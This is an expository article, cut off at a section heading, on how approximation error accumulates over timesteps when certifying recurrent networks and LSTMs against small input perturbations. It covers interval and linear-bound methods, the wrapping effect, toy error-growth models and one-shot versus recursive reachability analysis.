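# How approximation error builds up over timesteps when certifying recurrent neural networks

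## What it means to certify a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as speech, text, sensor readings or pen strokes, one element at a time. It carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each element to the next, so early inputs can affect the final output. As with other neural networks, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can change the output. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the example of a speech classifier that labels the word "stop" as "go" after a slight disturbance of the signal.

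Certification tries to prove that no small change to an input sequence would alter the network's answer. Testing cannot prove this, because infinitely many disturbed sequences lie near any given one, and a search that finds no harmful change may have missed one. A certificate covers all changes up to a stated size. Methods that scale to realistic networks compute with ranges of possible values and replace curved functions with straight-line bounds. Each replacement adds some error, and a recurrent network carries that error from one timestep into the next. On a long sequence, the accumulated error can make the proof fail even when no small change would alter the answer, and researchers disagree about where best to stop the buildup.

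### The networks

Let $x_t$ be the input vector at timestep $t$ (the frame) and $h_t$ the hidden state after that step. The plain recurrent network, in the notation of Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, has a single update rule:

$$h_t = \varphi(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

The matrix $W_h$ multiplies the previous hidden state, $W_x$ multiplies the new frame, and $b$ is a constant vector. The function $\varphi$ acts on each coordinate separately. It is usually tanh, an S-shaped curve with values between −1 and 1, or ReLU, $\max(0, v)$. After the last step $m$, a linear output layer turns $h_m$ into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

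Many practical systems use a more elaborate cell, the long short-term memory network or LSTM. It keeps a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and has six equations, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, write as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i) \\
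o_t &= \sigma(W_o [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o) \\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The brackets join the two vectors into one, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-v})$, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old cell state, keeping it when the gate is near 1 and erasing it when the gate is near 0. The vector $\tilde{c}_t$ holds candidate new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell state. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state, which feeds both the output layer and the gates of the next step. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, only the forget gate and the gated new content change the cell state, which is how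 the LSTM preserves information over many steps. Uncertainty about the cell state carries over in the same way, and a forget gate near 1 barely reduces it.

### The allowed perturbations and the certificate

A certificate always refers to one input sequence and one set of permitted changes. Let $\bar{x}_1, \dots, \bar{x}_m$ be the original frames. The usual set, which Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, adopted in the first method to give recurrent networks such guarantees, contains every sequence $X = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ with

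$$\|x_t - \bar{x}_t\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, m.$$

Each frame may move anywhere inside an $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around its original value. With $p = \infty$, every number in the frame may change by up to $\varepsilon$; with $p = 2$, $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the change; with $p = 1$, it limits the sum of the absolute changes. Ko and colleagues also treat a narrower set of perturbations in which only one frame moves, since the natural question for text is how hard it is to change the network's answer by altering a single word.

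The budget $\varepsilon$ applies to each frame separately, so an adversary can make a larger total change to a longer sequence. Under $p = 2$, the change to a whole sequence of $m$ frames can have length up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$. The same $\varepsilon$ is therefore a stricter requirement on 40 frames than on 10, even if the proof method is exact. Comparisons across sequence lengths mix this effect with the method's approximation error.

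Now let $F_i(X)$ be the score of class $i$, and let $j$ be the class the network predicts on the original sequence. (Most work starts from inputs that the network classifies correctly, so $j$ is also the true class.) Suppose that a method has computed numbers $\gamma_i^L$ and $\gamma_i^U$ with $\gamma_i^L \le F_i(X) \le \gamma_i^U$ for every allowed $X$. The certificate condition is

$$\gamma_j^L > \gamma_i^U \quad \text{for every } i \ne j.$$

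If the lowest possible score for class $j$ is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network predicts class $j$ on every allowed sequence. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, give a hypothetical example in which the bounds narrowly fail to certify the prediction, because the true class has a lower bound of 0.18 and its best rival has an upper bound of 0.21.

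The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The sequence that minimizes the score of class $j$ may differ from the one that maximizes its rival's, but comparing two separate bounds treats both extremes as happening together. Bounding the difference $F_j(X) - F_i(X)$ directly and checking that it stays above zero avoids this problem. Ryou and colleagues do this, and *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, defines the task as finding the minimum of that margin.

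Some papers fix $\varepsilon$ and report the share of test inputs they can certify, while others report the largest $\varepsilon$ they can certify for an input. Ko and colleagues find this largest $\varepsilon$ by binary search because their bounds can't be solved for it in closed form. In both cases, a certificate establishes only stability. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network that is confidently wrong on an input can receive a valid certificate that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

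### Sound, complete, and what a failure means

A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, is sound if it never certifies an input whose class some allowed perturbation could change. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a certificate or such a perturbation. An incomplete verifier returns either "robust" or "unknown".

Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues recount, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify.

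Guarantees are weaker for tanh networks and LSTMs, because nobody can yet promise a complete verifier for them, even with unlimited running time. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that an algorithm can always settle verification for networks with sigmoid and tanh only if another can decide statements about real numbers that involve the exponential function. Whether that second algorithm exists is an open problem in logic. *Verisig* (2018) shows that a weaker version of the problem, which relaxes every constraint by a small tolerance δ, is decidable for sigmoid networks.

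The methods that scale are sound but incomplete. When a verifier returns "unknown", the input may be non-robust, or it may be robust but the bounds too loose to prove it. Ryou and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, an LSTM cell with two hidden coordinates and a single input $x$ between −1.2 and 1.2. The answer is right as long as $h_2 - h_1$ is positive. The best linear bounds that their basic method can fit show only that $h_2 - h_1 \ge -0.11$, so the proof fails. Evaluating the cell's equations over the range gives a true minimum of about 0.10, at $x = 1.2$, so no allowed input flips the answer. The difference between a computed bound and the true extreme value is called slack, and here it is about 0.21.

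*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some inputs that complete verifiers show to be robust, particularly for networks whose training did not target the verifier being used. The certified share of a test set is therefore a lower bound on the robust share. Showing that an input is not robust requires finding a perturbation that changes its class, and attack algorithms search for these. The share of inputs that survive the attacks is an upper bound on the robust share.

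### Intervals, linear bounds and unrolling

A toy network makes the machinery concrete. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use one with a single hidden neuron that adds each input to its memory and cuts off at zero:

$$h_t = \max(0,\ h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1, −3 the hidden state takes the values 0.5, 2, 1, 0. We unroll the network by drawing one copy of this cell for each timestep, in a row from left to right. One arrow carries the hidden state from each copy to the next, and another brings in that timestep's input from below. The result is a feed-forward network with one layer per timestep that computes exactly the same function. Verifiers built for feed-forward networks can work on it, but its size grows in proportion to the sequence length, which makes exact solving impractical beyond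 short sequences.

Now let every input lie between −3 and 3. The simplest method passes intervals through the row of copies. The first hidden state lies in [0, 3], the second in [0, 6], and the fifth in [0, 15]. These ranges are exact, since five inputs of 3 bring the state to 15. So intervals can widen over timesteps without any error, because sometimes the range of states the network can reach widens just as much.

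Error appears when an uncertain value enters a calculation twice. Consider the largest possible rise in the hidden state from the first step to the second, $h_2 - h_1$. Interval arithmetic subtracts the lowest value of $h_1$ from the highest value of $h_2$, which gives 6 − 0 = 6. The true maximum is 3, because the state never rises by more than the input it has just received. Interval arithmetic overestimates the rise because it treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, even though $h_2$ includes $h_1$.

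Linear bounds keep part of that connection. Here $h_2 = \max(0, v)$ with $v = h_1 + x_2$ between −3 and 6, and over that interval the straight line $\tfrac{2}{3}v + 2$ lies on or above the ReLU. Substituting it gives

$$h_2 - h_1 \le \tfrac{2}{3}(h_1 + x_2) + 2 - h_1 = 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}h_1 \le 4.$$

Much of $h_1$ has cancelled, so the bound improves from 6 to 4. The remaining slack of 1 comes from the gap between the ReLU and the line above it. A pair of lines that bound a function from above and below is called a relaxation. It holds only over the interval it was computed for, and wider intervals generally make the lines looser.

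Ryou and colleagues store an interval and a pair of linear bounds for each neuron. To bound a later quantity, they replace each neuron in it with its linear bound in terms of earlier neurons, and repeat until only inputs remain. This procedure, called back-substitution, is exact for linear layers, so all of the approximation error comes from the nonlinear functions.

### What separates an unrolled network from an ordinary deep one

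Any deep network passes relaxation error from layer to layer. In an ordinary one, each layer has its own weights, so one layer may shrink a direction that the previous layer stretched. In an unrolled recurrent network, every layer has the same $W_h$. If the update stretches a direction by 10 per cent at each step without turning it, a disturbance along that direction is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. If the update shrinks it by 10 per cent instead, about half a per cent of the disturbance remains. Hamelbeck and Schiffer point out that when a network stretches disturbances in this way, no single limit on its sensitivity can hold for all sequence lengths. Computed bounds have their own growth factor, which can exceed 1 even when the network's is below 1.

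Recurrent networks also differ from image classifiers in where the perturbation enters. In an image classifier, all of it enters at the bottom layer, and Ko and colleagues note that earlier verifiers assumed this. In an unrolled recurrent network, a new frame with its own perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ enters at every layer. Uncertainty from the first frame passes through $m-1$ further updates, while uncertainty from the last frame passes through none. Because every frame adds uncertainty, even a network that forgets quickly never returns to a precisely known state. If each step keeps 90 per cent of the old uncertainty and adds one new unit, the total rises towards ten units.

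LSTMs add another difficulty because their gates multiply two uncertain quantities. If a cell value lies between 1 and 3, a forget gate known to equal 0.5 leaves it between 0.5 and 1.5. A forget gate known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves it between 0.4 and 1.8, because the uncertainty in the gate is multiplied by the size of the stored value. Each hidden unit computes three such products at each step: $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, $i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$ and $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. Each product is a curved surface over a rectangle of possible values, so a verifier has to enclose it between two planes instead of two lines. A simple formula gives the best enclosing lines for a single ReLU or tanh, but Ryou and colleagues observe that no closed formula gives the best planes for these products, so a verifier has to search for them numerically for each unit at each step.

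## How the error forms in one step and grows over many

A verifier that bounds each coordinate of the hidden state with a separate interval can lose precision at every timestep, even in a network with no gates or nonlinear functions.

### Boxes and the wrapping effect

Take a hidden state with two coordinates and an update that turns it by 45 degrees about the origin, with no input and no activation function:

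$$h_t = R\,h_{t-1}, \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose $h_0$ may lie anywhere in the square where both coordinates are between −1 and 1. Each step rotates the set of reachable states by 45 degrees without changing its size. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes has a radius (half its width) of √2. An interval verifier keeps only this box. At the next step it rotates the whole box, including the four corner regions that no real state can reach, so the new enclosing box has radius 2. The radius grows by a factor of √2 at every step, so after 10 steps it is 32. By then the true set has turned through 450 degrees and coincides with the original square, whose radius is 1.

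Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. Ramon Moore, who pioneered interval analysis in the 1960s, noticed it when he computed guaranteed bounds for differential equations, and he used rotation as an example. Nickel (1983), in *Using Interval Methods for the Numerical Solution of ODE's*, shows that if the rotation is continuous and the computer draws a new box after each small step, the boxes grow by a factor of $e^{2\pi}$, about 535, per revolution as the step size goes to zero. The factor is only 16 with 45-degree steps and about 42 with 30-degree steps. Smaller steps make the result worse because each new box adds its own corners.

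A disc would solve the problem for this system, since rotating a disc doesn't change its shape. Nickel warns that on other systems, discs and spheres are even more likely than boxes to produce exploding bounds. An update that stretches one direction and shrinks another turns a disc into an ellipse, and a new disc drawn around the ellipse includes extra area. Early remedies adapted the enclosing shape to the map. Moore used local coordinate systems, and William Kahan used ellipsoids with tilted axes.

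Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, studies the update $x_{n+1} = A x_n + b$, which is a recurrent network without its activation function. The exact iteration converges if the spectral radius of $A$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The interval widths, however, are multiplied at each step by $|A|$, which contains the absolute values of the entries of $A$. This is because interval arithmetic always adds uncertainties, so it can't use any cancellation between positive and negative weights.

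Her example is a small signal filter with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.9 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and an input known to within half a per cent at each step. The spectral radius of $A$ is about 0.949, and simulated runs settle near 14. The spectral radius of $|A|$ is about 2.208. The computed interval for the state is 0.1 wide after one step, 117 wide after 10 and more than $10^{33}$ wide after 100. The same thing can happen in a recurrent network whose weight matrix $W_h$ mixes positive and negative entries.

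### Linear bounds over two timesteps

Linear bounds keep the signs. Ko and colleagues' method, POPQORN, computes them for recurrent networks, and two timesteps are enough to show the whole procedure. Write $y_t$ for the pre-activation vector, the values just before the nonlinearity:

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= W_h h_0 + W_x x_1 + b, & h_1 &= \varphi(y_1), \\
y_2 &= W_h h_1 + W_x x_2 + b, & h_2 &= \varphi(y_2), \\
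F_j &= w_j h_2 + d_j.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $w_j$ is the row of output weights for class $j$ and $d_j$ is a constant. The aim is an upper bound on the score $F_j$ over all allowed inputs. Assume for now that the verifier already has an interval $[l, u]$ for every pre-activation and a relaxation over that interval:

$$\alpha^L v + \beta^L \;\le\; \varphi(v) \;\le\; \alpha^U v + \beta^U.$$

**Relax the last activation.** The score is a weighted sum of the values $\varphi(y_{2,r})$, where $r$ numbers the neurons. If the weight on a neuron is positive, a larger activation raises the score, so an upper bound on the score needs the upper line. If the weight is negative, it needs the lower line. Let $c_2 = w_j$ be the row of coefficients on $h_2$, and let $\lambda_{2,r}$ and $\mu_{2,r}$ be the slope and intercept of whichever line the sign of $c_{2,r}$ selects. With the slopes on the diagonal of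 a matrix $\Lambda_2$,

$$F_j \;\le\; c_2 \Lambda_2\, y_2 + c_2\, \mu_2 + d_j.$$

**Substitute.** The pre-activation $y_2$ is an exact linear function of $h_1$ and $x_2$, so

$$F_j \;\le\; c_2 \Lambda_2 W_h\, h_1 + c_2 \Lambda_2 W_x\, x_2 + c_2 \Lambda_2 b + c_2\, \mu_2 + d_j.$$

**Repeat.** The right-hand side has the same form as the original score, with $h_1$ in place of $h_2$ and a new coefficient row $c_1 = c_2 \Lambda_2 W_h$. The verifier selects lines for step 1 by the signs of $c_1$, substitutes $y_1$, and arrives at a bound that contains only inputs and constants:

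$$F_j^U(X) = c_1 \Lambda_1 W_h\, h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{2} \left( c_t \Lambda_t W_x\, x_t + c_t \Lambda_t b + c_t\, \mu_t \right) + d_j.$$

**Maximize over the inputs.** Each frame $x_t$ may move by at most $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm. Hölder's inequality gives the largest change that such a move can cause in a linear function with coefficient row $a$: it is $\varepsilon \|a\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For $p = \infty$ we have $q = 1$, and the formula is easy to see directly, since every number in the frame moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the function. The final bound is

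$$\gamma_j^U = F_j^U(\bar{X}) + \varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{2} \| c_t \Lambda_t W_x \|_q ,$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the original sequence. A lower bound follows in the same way with the two lines exchanged. To bound the difference between two scores, one starts from $w_j - w_i$ instead of $w_j$.

The intervals $[l, u]$ come from the same procedure. At step 1 the pre-activation is a linear function of $x_1$, so Hölder's inequality gives its exact range. The verifier uses that range to draw the lines for step 1, then bounds $y_2$ by treating each row of $W_h$ as an output row. It repeats this for each later step until every step has intervals, then makes one last backward pass from the scores. Ko and colleagues treat LSTMs similarly, using planes over two variables instead of lines.

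Back-substitution makes no error on the rotation. There is no activation function, so every slope is 1 and every intercept is 0, and the coefficient row on $h_0$ after 10 steps is a row of $R^{10}$. That matrix is a quarter turn, and each of its rows has a single nonzero entry, of size 1, so the bound on each coordinate is exactly 1. The wrapping effect is the difference between $|R|^{10}$, which interval arithmetic uses because it takes absolute values at every step, and $|R^{10}|$, which back-substitution uses because it takes them once at the end.

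Linear bounds introduce error once an activation function follows the rotation. After the first rotation, each coordinate ranges from −√2 to √2. If a ReLU acts on it, the upper line passes through the points $(-\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and $(\sqrt{2}, \sqrt{2})$, and at zero it is about 0.71 too high. The ReLU at the next step introduces another error.

### Where the slack comes from

The derivation makes it possible to say exactly where the final error originates. Since back-substitution is exact for linear layers, the bound rises above the true score only where a line replaces an activation. There it rises by the size of the coefficient times the distance between the line and the curve. Let $g_{t,r}$ be the relaxation gap, the distance at neuron $r$ of step $t$ between $\varphi$ and the line that the sign of $c_{t,r}$ selects. Adding up all the replacements gives, for any allowed input sequence $X$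 of length $m$,

$$F_j^U(X) - F_j(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \sum_{r} |c_{t,r}|\; g_{t,r}\big(y_{t,r}(X)\big).$$

The gaps on the right are evaluated at the true pre-activations for that input. Because this is an equality, the right side accounts for the error exactly.

The toy network from the previous section, $h_t = \max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with inputs between −3 and 3, can be used to check where the slack comes from. Linear bounds gave $h_2 - h_1 \le 4$, while the true maximum is 3, so the slack is 1. The coefficient on $h_2$ is 1, and after substitution the coefficient on $h_1$ is $\tfrac{2}{3} - 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. Two inputs that both reach the true maximum show the slack coming from different timesteps. For $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 3$, the second pre-activation is 3, where the upper line gives 4 and the ReLU gives 3, so all the slack comes from step 2. For $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 3$, the second pre-activation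 is 6, where the upper line touches the ReLU, so step 2 adds no slack. At step 1 the lower line gives 0 while $h_1$ is 3, and this gap of 3 times $\tfrac{1}{3}$, the size of the coefficient, gives the slack of 1.

The input that maximizes the linear bound may differ from the one that maximizes the true score. The slack in the final number $\gamma_j^U$ is at least the double sum at the input that maximizes the true score and at most the double sum at the input that maximizes the linear bound.

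A small gap can therefore do more harm than a large one if its coefficient is bigger. Lin and Hong illustrate their method with two ReLU neurons, one at step 1 with interval [−0.04, 0.09] and one at step 2 with interval [−0.02, 0.05]. They call the earlier neuron more harmful because its error passes through the recurrence before it reaches the output. The largest possible gaps are about 0.028 and 0.014. By the identity, the earlier neuron's direct contribution at those gaps is larger as long as its coefficient is more than about half the size of the later one's, which may not be true in a network where the influence of earlier steps fades quickly. But the earlier neuron's error also has an indirect effect because it widens the intervals at step 2.

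### Two ways for the error to grow

The identity contains two factors, and both can increase with the length of the sequence.

The coefficients are products of matrices. Repeating the rule $c_{t-1} = c_t \Lambda_t W_h$ from the last step backwards gives

$$c_t = w_j\, \Lambda_m W_h\, \Lambda_{m-1} W_h \cdots \Lambda_{t+1} W_h .$$

An error made at the first of 50 steps is multiplied by 49 relaxed step matrices $\Lambda W_h$. Early errors dominate the sum if these matrices stretch the coefficient row on average. If the matrices shrink it, as they do in networks built to contract, early errors fade and the total levels off.

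Knowing $W_h$ alone isn't enough to tell which will happen. The slopes in $\Lambda$ usually lie between 0 and 1, so one might expect them only to dampen the product, but they can also spoil a cancellation that kept the network stable. Revol's matrix $A$ shows this. Its spectral radius is about 0.949. If a relaxation gives the first neuron a slope of 0.5 and leaves the second at 1, the step matrix becomes

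$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.9 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 0.3 and 1.5. Coefficients would now grow by about half at each step. Whether the real network also becomes unstable depends on whether its activations really have such slopes at the states it visits.

The gaps grow too, because the lines have to hold over the whole computed interval, and slack from earlier steps makes that interval wider. For a ReLU whose interval contains zero, the best upper line joins the two endpoints of the curve. It is furthest from the curve at zero, where the gap is

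$$\frac{-l\,u}{u - l}.$$

When the interval is symmetric about zero, the gap is a quarter of the interval's width. For the interval [−1, 9] it is 0.9, or 9 per cent of the width. Multiplying both endpoints by a factor greater than 1 increases the gap by the same factor.

Wider intervals also create errors at neurons that had none. Suppose the true range of a pre-activation is [0.1, 0.5]. The ReLU is a straight line there, so its relaxation is exact. If earlier slack widens the computed interval by 0.2 on each side, to [−0.1, 0.7], the neuron becomes unstable, meaning that its interval contains zero, and its gap can be as large as 0.0875. The relaxation now has to cover negative pre-activations that no real input produces.

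Smooth activation functions such as tanh add little error when intervals are narrow. Over a short interval of width $w$, the gap between a curve and its best line is roughly $|\varphi''| w^2 / 8$, where $\varphi''$ measures the curvature. For tanh this is at most about $0.1\,w^2$, so an interval 0.2 wide gives a gap of about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for a ReLU on an interval of the same width centered on zero. But doubling the width quadruples the gap for tanh, so a tanh network may show almost no buildup while its intervals are small and rapid buildup once they widen.

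In preliminary experiments, Revol gave the entries of the matrix itself a width of one thousandth, and the computed widths grew by a factor of millions in fewer than five iterations. An activation function has a related effect because its slope depends on the state, and the verifier has only a range of possible states.

### A toy model of the buildup

One number per step is enough to show how these effects combine. Let $e_t$ be the error after step $t$, let $g$ be the factor by which each step multiplies the old error, and let $\delta$ be the new error that each step adds:

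$$e_{t+1} = g\,e_t + \delta, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

The solution is $e_n = \delta\,(g^n - 1)/(g - 1)$ for $g \ne 1$, and $e_n = n\delta$ for $g = 1$. This model is simplified, because in a real network the error grows at different rates in different directions, and those rates change from step to step. It still shows how strongly the error depends on $g$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the errors are as follows.

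| Growth factor $g$ | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 26 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

After 10 steps the four rows are hard to tell apart, and after 50 the largest error is more than a hundred times the smallest. Tests on short sequences can therefore miss the problem.

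So far each step adds a fixed amount. To include the widening of the gaps, let the new error grow with the old one, $\delta = 0.01 + 0.15\,e_t$. With $g = 0.9$ the recursion becomes

$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t + 0.01 + 0.15\,e_t = 1.05\,e_t + 0.01,$$

so the error follows the third row of the table and reaches about 2.1 after 50 steps instead of 0.10. The network in this example forgets a tenth of any disturbance at each step. The computed bounds still diverge, because the relaxation adds error faster than the network removes it.

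In this model, tighter relaxations help much more when the error growth comes from the relaxation gaps than when it comes from the network's own coefficients. With a fixed $\delta$ and $g = 1.1$, the error passes 1 at step 26, and halving $\delta$ delays this only to step 32. With feedback, halving the gap also halves the feedback term, and the recursion becomes $e_{t+1} = 0.975\,e_t + 0.005$. The error then never exceeds 0.2, however long the sequence.

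For smooth activations, a recurrence with a squared term, such as $e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t + \delta + 0.2\,e_t^2$, is more accurate than a linear one. With $\delta = 0.012$, the error $e_t$ settles at 0.2. With $\delta = 0.02$, it never settles and passes 1 before step 60. The new error at each step, $\delta$, increases with the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, so a verifier may succeed comfortably at one radius and fail badly at a slightly larger one.

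### Saturation and the class margin

The toy model's error can grow without limit, but the error in a tanh state cannot. Each coordinate always lies between −1 and 1, and a verifier can use those limits whenever its computed bounds are looser. The slack in one coordinate is therefore at most 2. With $g = 1.1$, the toy model's error reaches 2 at step 32, and from then on the verifier can bound the coordinate only by −1 and 1, which hold for any input. The score $F_j$ then lies within $\sum_r |w_{j,r}|$ of the constant $d_j$. This range is correct, but it usually overlaps with the ranges of the other classes, so the verifier cannot certify the prediction.

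ReLU states have no upper limit, and their bounds can keep growing exponentially. An LSTM's cell values grow at most linearly, because each step multiplies the old value by at most 1 and adds new content of size at most 1. Starting from zero, a cell value after 50 steps lies between −50 and 50. The hidden state stays within ±1, but the verifier still carries the cell state's wide range into the next step.

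Certification generally fails long before saturation. Let $M$ be the smallest true margin $F_j - F_i$ over all allowed inputs. The verifier's lower bound on this margin is $M$ minus the slack, so the proof succeeds only while the slack is below $M$. In Ryou and colleagues' small LSTM example, $M$ is about 0.10 and the slack is about 0.21, so the proof fails.

When a verifier's errors grow exponentially, a larger margin does little to extend its range. In the toy model with $g = 1.1$, doubling the margin from 1 to 2 extends the certificates from step 25 to step 31. With $g = 1$, the same change would extend them from step 100 to step 200.

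### Restarting at each step or returning to the first input

Back-substitution avoids the wrapping effect by carrying every bound back to the first input, which takes a lot of computation on long sequences. To find the intervals at step $t$, the verifier substitutes through $t$ steps, so a sequence of 40 steps takes $1 + 2 + \dots + 40 = 820$ substitutions. A verifier that draws a box after each step and restarts from it needs only 40. In Ko and colleagues' experiments on 16 graphics processors, bounds for 1,000 samples took about 4 hours on LSTMs with 4 frames and a day on LSTMs with 14, or about six times as long for three and a half times as many frames.

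In *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) compare the two strategies. They study systems in which a neural network computes the next state from the current one, such as a robot controlled by a network, and want to enclose all states that the system can reach. Their "recursive" analysis runs a verifier on one step, encloses the result in a simple shape, and starts the next step from that shape. Their "one-shot" analysis runs the same verifier on the unrolled network. They prove that one-shot bounds are never looser than recursive ones for a broad class of verifiers they call separable, which amount to solving an optimization problem with an independent constraint for each nonlinearity. This class includes backward linear bounds such as POPQORN's.

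The proof compares two optimization problems. In the one-shot problem, the verifier maximizes the output over all neuron values that satisfy the relaxed constraints. In the recursive problem, an intermediate state only has to lie inside the enclosing shape. The second problem allows every assignment that the first does, so its maximum is at least as high. It may be higher, because the shape contains states that no input sequence produces. Chen and colleagues call the resulting loss of precision "concretization error". The corners of the boxes in the rotation example are due entirely to this error.

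The theorem assumes that both strategies use the same relaxation at each neuron, but in practice they compute different intervals, so their relaxations may use different lines. One-shot intervals tend to be narrower, but if a line's slope is chosen based on the interval, a narrower interval could still lead to a worse line.

In one experiment, recursive analysis gave tighter boxes over two steps than one-shot analysis. The experiment used a ReLU network trained to imitate a two-dimensional oscillator and bounded its states with forward linear propagation, which carries linear formulas from the inputs towards the output instead of substituting backwards. The theorem doesn't cover this case because forward propagation doesn't correspond to any separable problem that the authors could identify. With backward propagation on the same network, one-shot analysis was tighter.

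Their main experiment used a network that predicts the motion of a pole balanced on a moving cart. The state has four coordinates, and each timestep passes through two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. A verifier based on linear programming, which enforces all the relaxed constraints at once, gave informative bounds for 30 steps in one-shot mode. In recursive mode, the boxes became too loose within 8 steps. The solver time for 8 steps was 161.3 seconds in one-shot mode and 3.1 seconds in recursive mode, so the more precise bounds took about fifty times as long to compute.

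Restarting from a shape with more faces loses less precision. On the oscillator, Chen and colleagues narrowed the gap between the two strategies by using polygons with eight sides instead of four. Adding faces is harder for a recurrent classifier, because its hidden state has many coordinates (32 to 128 in the plain networks and LSTMs that Ko and colleagues tested) and nobody knows in advance which of the many possible faces would help.

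A verifier can also draw new boxes less often. For the 45-degree rotation, drawing one every second step adds no error, because two turns make a quarter turn, which maps the box exactly onto itself. Revol tests the same idea on general linear updates by finding a number $k$ such that the spectral radius of $|A^k|$ is below 1 and drawing a box only every $k$ steps. The widths then converge with very little computation, but she regards the method as specific to this problem. It relies on the same matrix at every step, whereas in a network the relaxed matrices change with the intervals.

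*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) applies a version of this compromise to neural controllers. The algorithm covers the possible states with small rectangular cells, unrolls the system for $m$ steps from each cell, and covers the result with cells again. It must also analyse the shorter stretches of 1 to $m-1$ steps, because a safety proof must cover every step in between. For a recurrent network, a verifier could similarly limit how far back each substitution goes. With a limit of 5 steps, a 40-step sequence would need 190 substitutions instead of 820.

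Another way to avoid boxes is to carry the linear map from step to step. Nickel reports that he and Rudolf Lohner independently solved the wrapping problem for linear differential equations this way, following the corners of the initial set and rebuilding the set from their images. On the rotating system, simple intervals became hopelessly wide, but this method still gave error bounds of a few thousandths after more than 41 times as long. Lohner's later method chooses a new coordinate system at each step. In *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, Nedialkov and Jackson explain such improvements by the stability of the numerical scheme instead of the geometry of the boxes. According to Revol, they bound the growth of the initial uncertainty under Lohner's method by a constant times $\rho(A)^n$, where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the true matrix. A fixed change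 of coordinates has a weaker bound, in which the constant is also raised to the power $n$.

Affine arithmetic, which writes each uncertain quantity as a linear formula in shared unknowns, is a more general version of the same idea. In Revol's tests, it kept the widths under control for matrices with 10 rows. With 100 rows, it only delayed the divergence, and it took more than 70 seconds, while every other method took less than 0.2 seconds. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) still uses this idea in its software, which puts linear bounds for neural networks and polynomial approximations for known physics in one shared affine form and carries them forward one step at a time.

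None of these methods removes the error that the activations introduce. Chen and colleagues ran a second cart-pole experiment with backward linear bounds, on a system that combined a tanh network, a ReLU controller and a small disturbance at every step. One-shot analysis again gave tighter bounds than restarting, but it took 2.22 seconds compared with 1.01. They stopped after three steps because both strategies' bounds were too loose to be useful beyond that.

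## The case for tighter bounds on each step

In the toy model of error growth, halving the relaxation gap stopped the error from diverging and kept it from exceeding 0.2. Several research groups have built verifiers with smaller gaps, hoping to limit error growth in real networks in the same way.

For LSTMs, these groups concentrate on the products of gates and states. In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network and an LSTM on film reviews and certified changes to the vector for a single word. The average certified radius was 0.0207 for the plain network and 0.0080 for the LSTM. They suspect that the error from approximating multiplication grows at each step, which would not affect a plain network because it has no such products. The LSTM's smaller radius is only weak evidence for this explanation, since the LSTM may really be more sensitive to these changes.

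### Why products need planes

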